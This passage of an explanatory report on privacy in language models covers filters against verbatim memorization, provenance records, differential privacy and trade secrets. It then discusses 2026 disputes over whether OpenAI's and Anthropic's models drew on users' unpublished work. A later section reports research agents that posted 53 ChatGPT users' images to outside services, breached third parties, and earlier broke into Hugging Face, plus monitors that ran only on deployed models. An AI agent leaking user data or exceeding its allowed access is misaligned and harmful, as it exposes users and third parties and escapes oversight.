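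Exact matching is easy to evade. If the filter looks for ten digits in a row, a user can ask for the number in words or with a dash after every digit. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) argues that stopping exact copies isn't enough. Xiong and colleagues note that changing how the model picks its words isn't a reliable alternative either. The firm can convert spelled-out digits to numerals before checking, and should apply the filter to tool calls as well as chat replies. It could also block every phone number except its own helpline, which would catch numbers missing from its list.

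A filter that blocks text matching the training data can also confirm that a particular text was in that data, as a public search tool can. If the filter blocks a sentence from Dana's ticket but allows similar invented sentences, the ticket was probably in the data.

### Which safeguards need provenance records

Developers can use deduplication, masking, per-record differential privacy, regularisation and preference training without knowing a file's origin or history. The same is true of a filter that blocks anything resembling a phone number. Some of these methods do need labels showing which words are personal details.

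Exclusion and deletion depend on that history, because the firm has to find Dana's ticket and everything made from it. So does unlearning when it is used to remove one customer's data on request. Szep and colleagues didn't need the history because they applied unlearning to a general sample of names.

User-level privacy requires the firm to know which records belong to the same person. If the firm masks every name with the same label and deletes the link to the customer, it can no longer limit Dana's total contribution. It could give each customer a random code and keep the code outside the training text, but that code is still personal data. Similarly, a filter that matches private details can block Dana's number only if the firm keeps some form of it.

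### Ideas and trade secrets

Masking leaves ideas in place, including the reset-button fix in Dana's ticket. In OpenAI's example of its filter, the masked version of a business email hides the names, contact details, file number and launch date, but still shows that the company is revising the timeline for a second-quarter product rollout. By design, the filter often preserves context that isn't strongly linked to a person.

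Differential privacy helps protect a fix only if it appears in few tickets. If engineers gave the same advice in 200 tickets, the model can learn it as a general pattern, which the method is designed to allow. Applying the guarantee to each engineer's tickets as a group would protect a fix that only one engineer used, but a firm with a dozen engineers would need to add so much noise that the model would learn almost nothing.

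*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) treats confidential text as a separate problem from the one differential privacy addresses. It combines screening for sensitive passages with DP-SGD, and shows that models can still memorise secrets when the screening is imperfect. Screening for a trade secret is harder than for a phone number, because the screener has to recognise the secret however it is worded.

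The firm's engineers could list the fixes the firm wants to keep private, search the tickets for them by meaning, and exclude the matches. The support model then couldn't offer those fixes to customers who need them. If only the firm's staff need the fixes, the firm can keep them in a separate document store that the customer-facing model can't search.

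## Disputed cases in deployed systems

Removing the names from unpublished mathematics does not remove the idea that makes it valuable. In September 2026, two mathematicians who had used OpenAI's tools to work on a famous problem learned that OpenAI's own model had solved it. It is still unknown whether their drafts helped.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A million-dollar Millennium Prize problem asks whether, under these equations, a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, collaborated privately on related equations for almost a year. Willison (2026) says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they made extensive use of Claude and of Codex, OpenAI's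 coding tool, and had their breakthrough on 15 August. They proved blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, for a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. The approach, called forcing, came from published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems and set the model to work on all the open ones. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem, along with tools for running code and reading a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents first solved an Euler problem with no outside force, and the researchers passed that result to the Navier–Stokes agents. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof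 had about 10,000 agents working at once. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch, they had a proof of blowup with a smooth outside force. Another OpenAI model then wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The next day OpenAI contacted the pair to propose a joint announcement. Buckmaster had been putting the project's drafts into Codex throughout, and he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. In a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he says OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, and that he asked again about training and got no answer. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data, and adds, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

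OpenAI published its proof on 8 September. It wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that "no specific user data was accessed". It considered influence through training unlikely, but said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the company told The New York Times the following evening that it was categorically impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system "in any way, including training".

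### What the two-month limit leaves open

The second statement is firmer than the first but covers much less. It mentions only Buckmaster's prompts in Codex during two months of a project that lasted almost a year, leaving out Alpöge's prompts and OpenAI's other products. Both statements would be true if, for example, drafts from the spring, but not those from August, had entered a training run.

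The breakthrough of 15 August falls within the two months before 9 September, so if the statement is correct, the model can't have learned the finished Euler proof from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. But the pair had chosen their route and worked on it for months before July. An early draft explaining why forcing looked promising could have been useful training data even if it proved very little.

theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on a social network for mathematicians, asked within days why the denial covered only two months, and how OpenAI could be categorical about something it had been unable to rule out earlier. No public explanation from OpenAI appears to have followed. In late October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described a new way of releasing results, in which outside experts organise groups to understand them. That may help with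 disputes over credit, but it doesn't reveal what a model trained on.

A cut-off date could explain the change, though this is a guess. Suppose the newest user data in any of the model's training stages came from June. OpenAI could then rule out every later prompt by checking that date, without finding Buckmaster's. It could not use the date to rule out the earlier prompts. If it had also deleted the links between accounts and de-identified copies, a lineage query starting from his account would find nothing, whether or not his drafts were used in training. The company would then have to say that it could not rule out the older data, which is close to what it did say. Alternatively, Buckmaster's account settings or plan type could have excluded the recent prompts.

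Buckmaster drew a different conclusion from the dates. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), an investor's site that reproduces many of the public posts, includes one in which he reads the start of training on 28 August as an admission that OpenAI used data from after his discovery. But the start date supports neither side, because developers can collect a dataset months before they use it. They can also add new data during a run, and OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version of the model partway through the search.

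### Records that could test the claims

OpenAI's claims concern several ways an idea could be passed on, and a record that settles whether one occurred may not help with another. For example, "no specific user data was accessed" could be accurate even if the training data included the pair's drafts among millions of anonymous conversations, because nobody would have had to look up either mathematician.

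| Claim | Records that could test it |
|---|---|
| Nobody looked at the pair's data | Logs of who opened stored conversations, the agents' tool logs, and the contents of their stored copy of the internet |
| Recent Codex prompts had no influence | The date of the newest user data in every training stage, or proof that the account was ineligible |
| Older data probably didn't help | The history of the model, its earlier versions, its reward models and any synthetic data, back to the start of the project |
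| The researchers gave the agents no outside ideas | Every human prompt, with its time, and the messages between the researchers |
| The two proofs differ significantly | OpenAI's proof and all the pair's drafts, including unpublished ones |

The third row requires the most work, because a draft could have reached the model through synthetic examples, as Dana's conversation reached model C. The search would have to match the mathematics itself, in whatever notation a rewriting model had used.

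TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists what would settle the dispute: the type of account the mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge used for their sessions, whether OpenAI's rules allowed training on those sessions, and the agents' logs, if OpenAI publishes them. Buckmaster and Alpöge could publish their account plans and privacy settings themselves. If every account they used was excluded from training throughout, the remaining question would be whether OpenAI had followed its own rules.

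OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts and later the proof. The prompts matter because the researchers did more than state the problem. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who contacted the pair, had written that the model needed "very little human input", but the New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that researchers carried key ideas between the groups of agents. One of them, Dan Roberts, compared their role to a bumble bee's. According to TNW, Bubeck says the team had no research-level knowledge of fluid dynamics and couldn't have contributed to the mathematics. But a person could pass on a hint without that knowledge, so a complete set of dated prompts would be better evidence than the team's qualifications.

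According to the same article, Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on specially secured computers without live web access. These precautions would make it harder for an agent to fetch a draft during the search, but they don't affect anything the model had already learned.

### Rumour, public work and independent discovery

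The two projects are partly similar. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but Bubeck says in the article that OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem by totally different means. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the approaches looked different once he could see the pair's work.

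In a post that eChai Ventures reproduces, Alpöge says that on first reading, OpenAI's proof looked more like another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had than like the one they had published. If so, comparing it only with the published paper could make the projects look more different than they were. One would also have to compare the private drafts and know which of them had gone into Codex.

Still, OpenAI's agents did not need a private draft to discover forcing. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their programme, and the official description of the prize problem lists four versions, two of which allow an outside force. OpenAI says it assigned groups to all four. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's 166-page paper places its construction in a line of research that includes the pair's work. These public sources explain the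 general direction well, but not any detailed step that appears in the pair's drafts and nowhere in the literature, if there is one.

A rumour could also have helped, even if no data was shared. Willison compares the case with computer security, where a person who hears that a program has an undisclosed flaw can set agents to find it. Knowing that a problem has been solved makes an expensive search much easier to justify. He estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share, about 130 billion tokens, would cost $6.5 million at the same rate.

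How much the rumour revealed depends on its wording. Telling someone which of four versions of a problem to try takes only two bits of information, so a passing remark could be enough. But the rumour seems to have been badly garbled. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to trace it, and in his posts on eChai Ventures' page, every version leads back to somebody at OpenAI. He later heard that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", which would naturally mean that fluids always stay smooth, the opposite of what both teams were finding. A researcher who believed it would have sent the agents in the wrong direction. The economist Kevin Bryan wrote that OpenAI had pursued a path based partly on rumours of a promising strategy, and that it was unfair to suggest the company had trained on the pair's sessions. He gave no source for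 either claim in his post.

Independent discovery is also plausible. A team that included Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology announced its own Euler result within three hours of Buckmaster and Alpöge, using a different kind of neural network and no outside force. Several groups were evidently close to similar results that summer.

No current method for tracing an idea to its source can distinguish between these explanations. The cleanest experiment would be to retrain the model without the pair's data and repeat the search, perhaps several times, since one failure could be bad luck. An easier check would be to give the same task to a model trained before the project began. If that model found the same construction, the drafts would not be needed to explain it, but if it failed, that might only be because older models are weaker.

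Alpöge mentions that the pair made puns on the name of one of their constructions, which may have left an accidental canary. If the puns had never been public, finding one in the agents' messages would be hard to explain by chance. Not finding one would mean little, because a model can learn a construction without retaining its name. Alpöge compared the general form of the proof, not borrowed names.

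### What the providers' policies allow

OpenAI's policy may have allowed it to train on the drafts. According to Popular AI, OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it excludes content from its business products and API. Buckmaster says he paid for the tools from his research funds, but that doesn't establish which kind of account he used, because personal and business accounts can both be paid.

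OpenAI told Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*) that it removes metadata, names and contact details from people's conversations before training on them. Three people familiar with its practices told the reporters that the process may miss some identifying information. Mathematicians face a larger problem when the process works perfectly, because they then have a harder time showing that a draft was theirs.

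Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it, and would keep that data for up to five years. It said it would filter or obscure sensitive details. The change didn't apply to its business plans or to developers who use Claude through its API.

An opt-out changes which conversations a company may use, but it can't remove an idea from a model that has already trained on it. Customers also need to know what use they are refusing, and Willison complains that phrases such as "improve model performance" don't tell him. He asks whether a model could repeat an access key he had accidentally shown to Codex, and whether a competitor could ask about his company's plans six months after he had discussed them with ChatGPT. An OpenAI employee once assured him, without describing how, that the company takes great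 pains to prevent models from repeating keys, but even a perfect defence against that wouldn't settle whether a model could reveal his company's plans.

### The enzyme system

Anthropic faced a similar dispute the same month. It said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that biologists use to edit genes. In October, CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there. The Copenhagen team had shared that work with Claude.

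Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times, Anthropic replied that Claude had not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team can't access them.

That reply addresses training and direct access, but Mestre's own explanation requires neither. A biologist who knew the field, or had heard about the Copenhagen work at a conference, could have told the agents where to look. Training records couldn't settle whether this happened, so testing it would require Anthropic to release the instructions people gave the agents, including any that narrowed the search along the way.

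The denial about training also needs a precise scope. Anthropic's 2025 policy allows it to train on some users' conversations, so a record supporting the denial would have to identify the model that ran the search, the dates of its data, and whether the denial covers all user transcripts or only those eligible for a particular training run. The Copenhagen team could help by saying which kind of account it used.

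Coincidence is more plausible here than it would be for a long proof, because the enzyme system was already in the databases and two careful searches for unusual relatives of CRISPR could both find it. As of early October nobody knew what the system does, so the two sides couldn't compare explanations of its function, where borrowing might have been easier to see.

### Users' images that agents posted online

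In another case, nobody disputes that private data got out. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had transmitted training and evaluation data while using other companies' services, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The data included 53 images from ChatGPT users, which the agents had posted online. Seetharaman and colleagues report that OpenAI had most of the images taken down and was pressing the hosting companies to remove the rest. OpenAI declined to say when the agents had posted the images, or whether the images were AI-generated or showed real people.

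The agents had the images because OpenAI uses anonymised user data in part of its training. They leaked files they had been given, so the leak did not require the model's weights to have stored anything. Suppose an agent is asked to identify the faulty part in a photograph of Dana's heat pump, and uploads the photograph to a public image host so that a search tool can examine it. Testers would not detect this leak by giving the trained model the first half of Dana's ticket and looking for her phone number, or by asking it to describe her photograph. To find the leak, the company would have to inspect what its agents sent to other computers.

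It would also have to do this during training, because an audit of the finished model comes too late and the agents' traffic doesn't pass through a filter on the public chatbot. According to TNW, Brown said that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations. OpenAI says the transmissions happened before it introduced the safeguards described in its technical report on an earlier incident, in which its agents broke into the AI repository Hugging Face.

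If OpenAI's anonymisation process works as the company describes, tracing a leaked image back to the person who uploaded it should be hard. That protects the person from a stranger who finds the image, but it also makes it hard for OpenAI to warn them about the leak. The heat-pump firm faces the same conflict over the link between Dana's conversation and its de-identified copy.

The figure of 53 is a minimum. OpenAI expected its review of past agent activity to take months, and people close to the company told Seetharaman and colleagues that staff were still finding new incidents in the logs. Outside researchers had discovered many of the known incidents. OpenAI could also have detected incidents by planting images, each with a unique mark, much as planted keys exposed the theft of prompts in the Dragos study.

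### Why these cases don't give a rate

All three cases were discovered in unusual circumstances. Buckmaster and Alpöge had finished their work within weeks of OpenAI's announcement and knew the subject well enough to recognise the method. Mestre recognised an enzyme system that few other people had seen. Most users whose ideas influenced a model would never find out. If a competitor's technician got the reset-button fix from a chatbot, Dana and the firm probably wouldn't hear of it, and the technician would have no reason to think it was private.

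Coincidences, however, inflate the count of apparent leaks. Suppose that 2,000 research groups have discussed unpublished results with a chatbot, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of seeing the provider's model reach the same result independently. About two groups a year would then have a convincing but mistaken case that their work had leaked. That number would rise as models solved more problems, even if companies stopped training on conversations.

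The image leak has a firm count of 53 images found so far, but its rate is unknown because OpenAI hasn't said how many user images its agents handled or how many tasks gave them internet access. A leak of 53 images out of ten thousand would point to a very different problem from 53 out of a billion.

A provider could estimate how often something a user types reaches a later model by planting canaries in volunteers' accounts, some with training allowed and some with it switched off, and testing later models for them. Detecting canaries from the opted-out accounts would reveal a fault in the company's data handling. If only canaries from the other accounts were detected, the results would give a first estimate of the rate.
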